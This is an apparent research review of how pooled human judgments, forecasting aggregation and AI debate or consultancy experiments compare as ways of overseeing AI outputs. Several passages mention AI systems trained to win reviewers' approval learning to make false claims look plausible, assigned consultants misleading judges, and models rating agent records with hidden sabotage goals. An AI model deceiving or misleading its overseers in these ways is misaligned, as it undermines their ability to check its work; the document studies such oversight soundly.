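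The researchers then formed groups of 5 to 90 from thousands of people's existing answers, did the same with repeated runs of GPT-4o, and took the most common answer in each group. In their statistical model, a typical human group was right 99.8% of the time on the original test and 96.0% on the newer one, compared with 95.9% and 92.4% for groups of GPT-4o runs. On the newer test, human groups needed about nine people to outperform an equal number of GPT-4o runs. GPT-4o gained little from extra votes because it gave nearly the same answers every time, much like the single-model juries that Yang and colleagues studied.

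A score of 99.8% also means that the most popular answer was right for practically every photograph. This is partly because Baron-Cohen and colleagues, when they created the original test in 2001, kept only photographs for which at least half of a trial group picked the intended word. A crowd is very unlikely to fail on such a test, but nobody can filter an AI's outputs this way before asking people to review them.

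### Rules for combining answers

The simplest rule is to choose the answer with the most votes. It requires no information about the voters and has no weights that could be fitted to chance patterns in past data. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that more sophisticated rules rarely beat it consistently. The rule fails whenever most voters are wrong.

Another option is to give more weight to confident voters, or to let the most confident one decide. This helps if only a few people know the answer to each question and they realize it. Bownds (2017) describes a study of people searching large images, in which averaging their confidence worked better than a majority vote because different members had the most expertise on different decisions.

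Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help when people on both sides are equally sure. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes were about as confident as those who said no, so the confidence-weighted vote still gave the wrong answer.

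Prelec and colleagues ask each person to answer the question and to predict what percentage of people will say yes. People who believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. Suppose 60% vote yes, but the average prediction was 75%. "No" then has 40% of the votes when people expected 25%, so the rule selects it as the "surprisingly popular" answer. Prelec and colleagues prove that this works for ideal reasoners if the group has enough evidence to settle the question. They also prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can do the same.

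Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where the researchers also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The improvement over majority voting was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge questions, where most average predictions were close to an even split and gave the rule little information to use. The rule also fails if nobody has the crucial information or if the available evidence is misleading, and voters can manipulate it by understating the support they expect for the answer they want to win.

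Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) recommend ranking judges by past accuracy and averaging the answers of only the top few. In 90 existing datasets, they found that five good judges were usually enough. The Fuqua School of Business's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes their results for panels of economists, where the ten with the best recent records were more accurate than the whole panel.

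Selecting judges by skill depends on a reliable record of their past accuracy. Huang, Broomell and Golman warn in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that weighting judges by estimated skill can do worse than a simple average if the estimates are poor. In the fact-checking study, restricting the crowd to people with above-average political knowledge, or to those who scored well on a test of analytic thinking, roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the benchmark. Neither restriction significantly improved the results of a crowd of 26.

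Building such a record requires questions with known answers, which are scarce in the areas where AI oversight is hardest. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) found that people whose decisions resemble other people's tend to be more accurate, so a developer could instead use this similarity to select reviewers without an answer key. On questions that most people get wrong, though, this method would select the reviewers who most often share the majority's mistake.

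### What discussion changes

Lorenz and colleagues showed in 2011 that when people see each other's estimates, the estimates move closer together without the average becoming much more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that if the group started out biased, its members cluster more tightly around the wrong value, and an observer can mistake their agreement for evidence that they are right.

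People who talk can exchange reasons as well as numbers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues tested this on a live audience of 5,180. Each person first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again on their own.

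The average of four groups' answers had an error 49.2% smaller than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers. The groups also did better than independent answers collected in the same total time. Four groups of five used about 27 person-minutes per question, counting both the initial answers and the discussion, which is enough time to collect 80 independent answers. But one group's answer was no better than the average of five separate people's answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of ten people's. The advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of at least three groups.

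Answering a second time does not alone explain the improvement. On questions that groups had not discussed, averaging the final answers reduced the error by less than 3% compared with averaging the initial ones. Discussion made answers within each group more alike, as research on social influence would predict, but it made the groups differ more from each other, so averaging across groups could cancel out some of their errors. The average of five final answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's initial answers.

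In a smaller laboratory version, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of how they had reached agreement. This might be why the result differs from studies in which people saw only other people's numbers. Another possible reason, given in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, is that the effect of social influence depends on how the group's initial estimates are spread.

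For oversight, these results support having several small panels discuss an item separately, then taking a vote or an average across the panels. But the results come from numerical estimates, and a panel that has to accept or reject an output can't compromise between two answers. Panels that all start with the same misconception may also become more certain of it.

### When most people share the error

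The audience's average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344 meters, and the true height is 324. Their average guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, and the right answer is 134. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, suggests that people counted the famous emperors they could remember. If so, nearly everyone made the same mistake, and a larger audience would have made it too.

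Voting can make a shared mistake like this worse. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to estimate the prices of twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognized this only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, which is a sensible reason for one person to guess low. A vote counts that reason once for every person, so it outweighs the judgment of the few who have noticed something special about the work.

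Mistakes like these can make a large crowd less accurate than a small one. According to the Santa Fe Institute, research by Mirta Galesic and colleagues found that groups of about five to seven are likely to do better than larger ones at choices such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. Suppose people are right 85% of the time on three-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. One person is then right 67% of the time, a majority of five 71%, and a very large crowd only 60%. As the group grows, the gains on the easy questions at first outweigh the losses on the hard ones, which behave like the trap items described earlier.

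Hard questions of this kind are likely to be common in AI oversight, partly because the material is specialized. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* tested people on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well, such as mirror life, which is hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules. Before any AI help, participants in its single-judge experiments picked the true statement out of a pair 41% to 51% of the time. The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken view of the topic, so the scores partly reflect the design. But if people were right 41% of the time on every pair, a majority of five would be right only about 34% of the time.

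Training an AI to win reviewers' approval can add to the problem, because the AI may learn to make its false claims look as plausible as its true ones. The laypeople in the fact-checking study did well without doing any research, so they must have relied on how plausible a headline looked and who had published it. Such clues work as long as false claims tend to look less plausible than true ones.

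Asking reviewers to predict each other's votes could correct some of the mistakes that most of them share, but only if someone on the panel knows better. If one person in ten has the relevant knowledge, there is a 59% chance that nobody on a panel of five has it.

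## Forecasting with and without machine aids

People who forecast world events work on questions whose answers neither a person nor an AI system can look up yet, such as how many commercial flights will operate worldwide on the last day of the year. The answers become known within weeks or months, and researchers can then score each forecast exactly, without relying on an expert's opinion or a popular vote. Researchers also routinely pool forecasts, so a study of a machine aid will often report the aid's effect on the pooled forecast as well as on individuals.

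### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and the standard measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores as follows:

- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
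- The event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects a score of 0.16 if they say 80%, and 0.18 if they exaggerate to 95%.

Some researchers add up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, including "no". This doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

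### From many forecasts to one

Suppose five people forecast whether a central bank will raise interest rates by December. Four recently said 60%, 70%, 70% and 80%. The fifth said 40% two months ago and hasn't looked at the question since. The mean is 64% and the median is 70%. The median is less sensitive to one stray forecast. It would still be 70% if the fifth person had said 5%.

The next step is to give some forecasts more weight than others. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that kept only the most recent 40% of each question's forecasts and gave less weight to the older ones among those. It gave more weight to people with good records, people who updated often in small steps, and people who wrote longer explanations with more sources. In the example, suppose the old forecast gets a weight of 1, the person who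 said 80% has the best record and gets 3, and the others get 2 each. The weighted mean is then 68%.

The last step, extremising, pushes the pooled forecast away from 50% because forecasters often hold different information. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each reads a different report that justifies moving to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is 70%. But if the two reports contain independent evidence, someone who had read both would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or about 84%. If the two people had read the same report, 70% would be right and extremising would be a mistake.

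A common formula converts the pooled probability into odds, raises the odds to a power, and converts the result back. With a power of 2, the weighted mean of 68% becomes 82%.

| Method | Pooled forecast | Brier score if rates rise | Brier score if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 64% | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Median | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Weighted mean | 68% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Weighted mean, extremised | 82% | 0.03 | 0.67 |

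Extremising worsens the score more when the crowd is on the wrong side than it improves the score when the crowd is on the right side. Moving from 68% to 82% improves the average score only if events of this kind happen more than 75% of the time, which is the midpoint between the two forecasts. Researchers therefore have to choose the power using past questions with known outcomes.

The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011, tested these steps on questions about world politics. Using forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 events, Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that averaging the log odds and then extremising was more accurate than several widely used pooling methods. Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to prediction markets, where they traded on outcomes,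 or to polls, where they stated probabilities alone or in teams. Across 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But after the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past accuracy and recalibrated the result, the team polls were more accurate than the markets.

The choice of pooling method can determine whether machine-aided forecasts appear more accurate than pooled unaided ones. A researcher who compares a machine aid only with the simple mean of unaided forecasts may credit the aid with a gain that a better pooling method would have produced without it.

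### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA later ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether machine predictions could improve on crowds. Benjamin and colleagues entered a system called SAGE in an eight-month trial in 2019, with 398 questions on subjects such as elections, disease and oil prices. They recruited 547 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to see historical charts, charts with a statistical model's prediction, or charts with several models they could adjust. IARPA's evaluators ran a control group of 538 people on a separate platform without charts or models.

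Benjamin and colleagues standardised the Brier scores to allow for some questions being harder than others. Lower scores are still better, and the last column gives the score that the best quarter of results equalled or beat.

| What forecasters could see | Mean | Median | Best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charts or models (control) | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
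| Charts and one model | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Charts and adjustable models | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Forecasters with no machine help did best by both the mean and the median. Only the more skilled forecasters seem to have gained from seeing a model's predictions. The control group used a different website, which may explain some of the difference. Only 177 of the questions had charts and model predictions.

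The pooled results look better with machine aids. SAGE's best pooled forecast had a Brier score of 0.3065 on the 0-to-2 scale, about 10% lower than the control group's best, at 0.3398. However, SAGE's forecast drew on 1,085 people, including the 538 in the control group's forecast.

Benjamin and colleagues reanalyzed the competition's data to find the source of SAGE's advantage. Applying SAGE's pooling method to the control group's forecasts alone produced 31% of it. Adding SAGE's own 547 forecasters, which doubled the number of people, brought this to 97%, and adding the models' predictions to the pool supplied the rest. But 357 of the added forecasters were in groups that could see model predictions, so the overall result can't separate the effect of the aid from the effect of the extra people.

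On questions for which SAGE's strongest model was available, pooled forecasts from people who could see model predictions had Brier scores 6% better than pooled forecasts from people who couldn't. Adding the models' own predictions to the pool improved scores by another 2% to 3%. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own. If the gains are real, the aid improved pooled forecasts more than it improved the typical forecaster's, perhaps because the pooling method gave extra weight to skilled people who knew how to use the aid.

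Changes that involved no machine predictions achieved about as much. In a simulation, the researchers used simple averages, dropped the worst forecasters each time a batch of questions closed, and capped the number of forecasts on popular questions. The Brier score fell from 0.397 to 0.375, an improvement of almost 6%, with 38% of the forecasts. Keeping a random 62% of the forecasts instead worsened the score slightly, to 0.402. A half-hour training course also improved individual accuracy by about half a standard deviation compared with reading popular articles on forecasting, although part of the course taught people how to use the models.

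The models were most useful when there were few human forecasters. SAGE's best pooling method gave a model's prediction the same weight as eight average forecasters on questions with a clear data series, and four on other questions. When the researchers deleted forecasters at random, the pool that included models lost less accuracy. Models and people also tended to do badly on different questions. On 153 questions, the correlation between the scores of a leading model and those of a human pool was 0.3.

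### Language-model assistants

The models in SAGE produced numbers and charts, whereas Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested an aid that people could talk to. In November 2023, they asked online participants six questions with numerical answers, including the flight question above, the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December, and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Some participants had a GPT-4 Turbo assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster, one of the few people with exceptional forecasting records. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened.

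Schoenegger and colleagues gave a control group an older, weaker chatbot that had been told not to make forecasts, because they wanted every group to engage with the questions to the same extent. The control group was therefore not strictly unaided, so the experiment can't rule out that all the chatbots made forecasts worse than they would have been with no chatbot, though the researchers think this is unlikely.

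The analysis covered 991 people. The researchers measured the gap between each forecast and the true value, scaled so that they could average it across questions. They also reported medians to measure each group's pooled accuracy. After seeing the data, they decided to repeat the analysis without the Bitcoin question because it distorted the results.

| Error (lower is better) | Control | Superforecaster assistant | Biased assistant |
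|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average individual, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the assistants reduced the average individual's error by 24% and 28%. The superforecaster assistant made no clear difference to the group median. Without the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant reduced individual error by 29% but nearly doubled the group median's error.

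This is what one would expect if the assistant replaced scattered mistakes with a shared one. The researchers asked the biased assistant for its own forecasts, which were too high on all six questions and nearly six times the true value on the question about migrants. Such advice could still help someone who would otherwise have guessed wildly, but if it pushes everyone in the same direction, it also shifts the median. High advice happened to help on the Bitcoin question because many people had guessed far too low, apparently confusing the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin.

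Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that the effect on pooled accuracy is unclear, because it changes direction when one question is removed. They describe the medians as results for the median forecast, but their account of the calculation could also fit the median of individual errors, which would measure the accuracy of a typical forecaster rather than the pool.

If the figures do describe the median forecast, pooling reduced error more than either assistant did. The control group's median forecast had an error of 0.55, compared with 0.68 and 0.64 for the average person using each of the two GPT-4 Turbo assistants, and the difference was larger without the Bitcoin question. But the pool had more than 200 people, far more than a developer would assign to one AI output, and the paper gives no result for a pool of five.

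### AI forecasters against human pools in 2026

By late 2026, the best AI systems could forecast about as accurately on standard questions as a pool of top human forecasters. They had improved quickly. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in 2023 GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% to every question. A year later, the pooled forecasts of twelve language models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people.

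The most direct comparison comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which gives the same questions to AI systems and ten professional forecasters, and hides the professionals' answers from the AIs. It takes the median of each side's yes-or-no forecasts. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans won. The ten best AI forecasters scored −20.03 as a team in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 they scored −0.26, a difference from zero that is far from statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

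Pooling seems to have narrowed the AIs' gap with the human professionals. In the spring tournament, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual AI on the 99 shared questions, yet the AI and human teams scored almost the same. Metaculus found that the best AI alone scored −4.51 against the human team, while AI teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because the extra members were less accurate, so a few good forecasters were better than the full pool, as with human crowds. In the summer, a team of all 274 AIs scored −12.08.

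The evidence from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is more disputed. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms. That spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had still placed the best AI behind superforecasters on those questions, with a Brier score of 0.059 compared with 0.039.

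Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison, but its point is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute explains in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the newest systems and the original superforecasters have no questions in common, so it has to compare them by estimating how hard each question was. The institute acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

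*AIA Forecaster* (2025) based an earlier claim of parity on questions whose outcomes were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the scores as 0.108 for the AI and 0.111 for the superforecaster median. The system's web searches can turn up the answers to past questions, and the researchers detected such leaks in 1.65% of search results. The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence because they avoid both this problem and an old human baseline.

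Some AI forecasts also incorporate human forecasts. ForecastBench can show entrants the current market price, which is a pooled forecast by the people trading. *Foresight Arena* reports that access to the crowd's forecast on market questions improved the best Brier score among early models from about 0.136 to 0.122. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that by August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had scored worse than the price they were given. A system that copied the price would have outscored them without adding any information of its own. No forecaster, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten the price.

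De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. A tournament's human team is therefore no longer a pooled unaided baseline unless the rules forbid AI use. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, also reports that AIs held five of the top ten places in August in a Metaculus competition open to both people and AIs, but regards such contests as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

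AI forecasts are now cheaper than those from teams of skilled people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. People may still do better on less standard questions. In tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers who spoke to Alexander thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

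### From forecasts to AI outputs

People who write forecasting questions try to be clear, and the answers, such as the number of flights on New Year's Eve, do not depend on what forecasters tend to overlook. A pool's record on these questions is therefore likely to overstate how well the same people would judge an AI trained to win their approval. The aid's record is also likely to overstate how much it would help with such an AI, since SAGE's models were not built to persuade anyone.

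Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested pooled AI judgments on material that does involve deception. They adapted an earlier experiment in which people gave separate estimates and then tried to reach a consensus in small online chat groups. Small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google read 50 records of an AI agent at work and rated how suspicious each one looked. Half of the records involved a hidden malicious goal. On the 25 records with sabotage, the ratings that groups of three models agreed on after a discussion were more accurate than the average of the same models' separate ratings. The models had almost no trouble with the harmless records.

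The same method improved forecasts of World Cup matches, so at least one way of pooling has worked on both kinds of task. But the judges were all AI models, and the records came from an existing dataset, so the agents could not adapt to this panel. In two of the other experiments, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tried groups of copies of one model, and these gained nothing from discussion.

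The more elaborate pooling methods would be harder to transfer to reviewing AI outputs. Forecasters build a track record as events unfold, but reviewers often can't. Even in SAGE, few questions had been settled in the early months, and complex pooling methods suffered from the lack of data. A developer without track records for its reviewers can still take a median or a majority vote.

Extremising needs particular care when reviewers have AI help. The method assumes that each person knows something the others don't. If five reviewers read the same AI critique and each become 70% sure that an output is flawed, much of their confidence comes from that critique. Raising the pooled figure to 84% would count it more than once.

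Forecasters also share some mistakes that neither pooling nor machine help has removed. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics) by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. Averaging the human and AI forecasts would still have given 5%.

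## Debate experiments

To test debate, researchers need questions whose answers they know and judges who can't easily find those answers. In most experiments, the debaters can read a text that is hidden from the judge. Others recruit judges who lack a skill or hold strong opinions about the topic, or use a weaker AI model as the judge. The choice affects how well unaided people could do on the same questions, and so how hard a pooled unaided baseline would be to beat.

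### Judges who have not read the story

Many of the experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for the right answer and for one wrong answer to each question. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with up to three quotations from the story. The researchers gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All the workers could open the story but did not have time to read it. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments.

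On the largest group of questions, workers were right 68% of the time with the story alone and 73% with the quotations. Adding the arguments to the quotations did not improve accuracy, which was 72%.

Three people judged each question in each condition, and majority votes were again most accurate with quotations but no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. This compares three aided people with three unaided people, so it doesn't show whether three unaided people would do better than one aided person. If the workers who had only the story made independent mistakes, a majority of three would be right 76% of the time, more often than one worker with quotations. The real figure is probably lower, because the researchers had picked wrong answers that tempted earlier readers. But the two arguments for each question cost about $3.60 to write, enough to pay eight more judges. AI debaters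 would remove most of that cost.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added rebuttals in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They selected 16 good judges, gave them up to five minutes for each judgment and allowed them to abstain. The judges were right 75% of the time with the story and quotations, 73% when they also had arguments, and 72% after reading the rebuttals as well. The differences were not statistically significant. The experiment had no story-only condition, and the scores are for individual judges.

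Michael and colleagues tested debate under more favorable conditions. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team, and judges could question them and decide when to end the debate. The judges, who could not open the story, were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy several months into the project and the participants changed over time. The accuracy figures are again for individual judges.

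Each judge's score in this experiment was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped immediately and said 50% would score −1. Only judges of human debates did better than this on average, scoring −0.89. Judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the averages were −1.20 for debate and −1.16 for consultancy.

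GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Overall, they were right 78% of the time with GPT-4 debates and 80% with GPT-4 consultancies, so debate had no advantage.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and picked the most persuasive one. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Naive judges were right 60% of the time.

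### What naive judges know

A naive judge in this experiment sees the question and the two possible answers, with no story, quotations or arguments. One question Parrish and colleagues used asks what the alien ship in a story is mainly concerned about. The choices are delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. People who haven't read the story can only guess which sounds more likely. Such guesses are right somewhat more often than chance, which would explain the 60%.

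Voting can't make these guesses much more accurate. If each naive judge had a 60% chance of being right on every question and guessed independently, it would take about 33 of them to match the 88% accuracy of one person judging a debate. Real guesses would be correlated, since everyone relies on how plausible the answers sound. A larger group would settle more firmly on whichever answer sounds more plausible, and the researchers had chosen wrong answers that readers found tempting. A debate judge sees quotations from the story, which no number of naive judges can supply.

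Khan and colleagues collected about 20 naive judgments on each of 24 questions, which would be enough to measure the accuracy of a naive vote directly, but they report pooled results only for debate and consultancy. With up to six votes per question, weighted by confidence, accuracy with debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, accuracy would have been about 99%, so few of the mistakes in these debates seem to have been shared. There were only 47 questions, though, so each one accounts for about two percentage points. They leave open whether voting corrected the judges' lapses or made up for poor performances by the debaters arguing for the right answer.

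People with access to the story would be a stronger baseline, but their accuracy would depend on how long they had to read it. Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so a vote among such readers would score close to 100%. Both teams also required that most people given 45 seconds with the story answer incorrectly, which would make a vote among hurried readers look unusually inaccurate.

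The story is hidden from the judges because it represents knowledge that an advanced AI has and its human supervisors don't. For a developer whose reviewers can look things up, however, the 28-point gap between debate and naive judging greatly overstates the likely benefit, because part of the gap comes from giving one group evidence and the other none.

The quotations in a debate may matter more than the arguments. When Khan and colleagues used AI judges, accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with quotations and arguments, and lowest with arguments alone. Among the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, adding arguments to quotations also didn't help. Debate may still be a good way to collect quotations, because each side has a reason to look for ones the other would leave out. But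 a reviewer might get much of the benefit from a tool that finds relevant passages for both answers without arguing for either.

### The dispute over consultancy

Critics object that consultancy is too easy to beat. The consultant is wrong half the time by design, so a judge who always believed it would be right only 50% of the time. That is worse than naive guessing in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Ordinary AI assistants are right more than half the time on many tasks, so a judge might do as well with one as with a debate.

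Michael and colleagues defend the comparison as a test of what happens when the adviser is misleading, as an AI trained to win people's approval may be. A developer trying to find out whether an AI's advice is usually right can't assume that it is. The even split between right and wrong advice also matches debate, where each answer has one advocate and the judge has no reason to favor either in advance.

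Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get from a dishonest consultant a crucial piece of evidence that an opposing debater could have quoted. Khan and colleagues found that making consultants more persuasive reduced AI judges' accuracy, but making debaters more persuasive increased it.

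Comparing debate with consultancy is a reasonable way to test whether debate protects judges from a misleading adviser, but it does not show whether judges need an adviser or how well several unaided people would do.

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears both sides and each side can answer the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the effects of these two differences with a condition called double consultancy, where an AI judge reads one consultant for each answer but the consultants don't respond to each other.

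| What the judge read | Accuracy on easier questions | Accuracy on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat ordinary consultancy by nine points on both sets of questions. Hearing a second consultant accounts for almost all of that gain on the easier questions and more than half on the harder ones. Only the remainder, 0.3 points on the easier questions and 3.7 on the harder ones, can come from the debaters answering each other.

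### Judges who cannot program

Someone who hasn't read a story could still understand it, but a person supervising a very capable AI may lack the skill to follow its work at all. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes how a group at New York University tried to recreate this problem by asking people who couldn't program to judge questions about code. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the output the program would produce. They could question the AI systems and search the web. Five people took part in each of two pilots, which consisted of ten debates and ten consultancies.

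In the first pilot, the AI systems could not defend wrong answers convincingly. In one problem, a program counted how many sentences in a text began with the word "I", so it would return zero for the text "Hello world". An AI consultant assigned to defend the answer "one" appealed to the program's "abstract" logic and had no better argument when the judge pressed it. The researchers then tried harder problems and a different model, Claude 3 Opus, but the systems made too many mistakes even when defending the right answer, such as telling a judge that 14 is less than 5.

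The group dropped the project in that form but did not treat it as evidence against debate. They had wanted to know whether debate protects people from an expert who can mislead them, but their experts could not mislead the judges, as was clear from how well judges did with consultancy. Consultancy can therefore also be used to check that the adviser is misleading enough for the experiment to be informative.

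The pilots also had no unaided condition. Including one might have shown that the skill gap was smaller than the researchers intended. At least one judge found the answer without relying on the AI, by working through the program step by step. If other non-programmers could do the same, a vote among five of them might have been hard to beat on the easier problems. Even with a complete set of comparisons, 20 sessions per pilot would have been too few to settle much.

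### Judges with strong opinions

Michael and colleagues' judges had no prior opinion about events in an obscure story. But people often have opinions about the questions an AI answers, and a debate might only give them better reasons for what they already believe. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 skeptics.

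Each person first said whether a claim was true, then went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o and answered again. A session took about 11 minutes. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points over participants' first answers, both among people with mainstream views and among skeptics. The headline result that debate helped the mainstream group most comes from comparing debate with consultancy, which lowered that group's accuracy by more than seven points. The mainstream group was 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Among skeptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

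Rahman and colleagues also break down the consultancy results by whether the consultant was right, which shows how the even split between right and wrong consultants affects the average.

| What the judge heard | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| A consultant defending the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| A consultant defending the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

An honest consultant helped much more than a debate did, but a dishonest one did more harm than the honest one did good. On these figures, consultancy would match debate if the consultant were right about 70% of the time, and would beat it if the consultant were right more often. This estimate assumes that a consultant that chose its own answers would be no more convincing when wrong than one that researchers had assigned to argue for the wrong answer. It might well be more convincing, since an AI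 is likely to make mistakes on questions where the wrong answer looks good.

The first answers also give a rough idea of what pooling could do. If each person were right 63% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority of three would be right 69% of the time and a majority of five 73%, compared with 70% for one person after a debate. First answers take far less than 11 minutes. Rahman and colleagues collected an average of at least seven first answers per claim, but report accuracy only for individual sessions. Majorities of these real answers might have been right less often, because the researchers chose claims with plausible false versions and chose people for their beliefs, so people may have made the same mistakes. Mixing believers and skeptics could have cancelled some of those mistakes.

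The experiment had no group that spent the 11 minutes researching the claim without AI. The debaters had access to relevant scientific sources, so some of the seven-point gain may have come from evidence that an unaided person could have found.

The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change to those about COVID-19. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics, so the result is not specific to COVID-19.

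### AI models as judges

Experiments with people are slow, which limits how many tasks and conditions researchers can try. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges instead. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and reading comprehension. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models.

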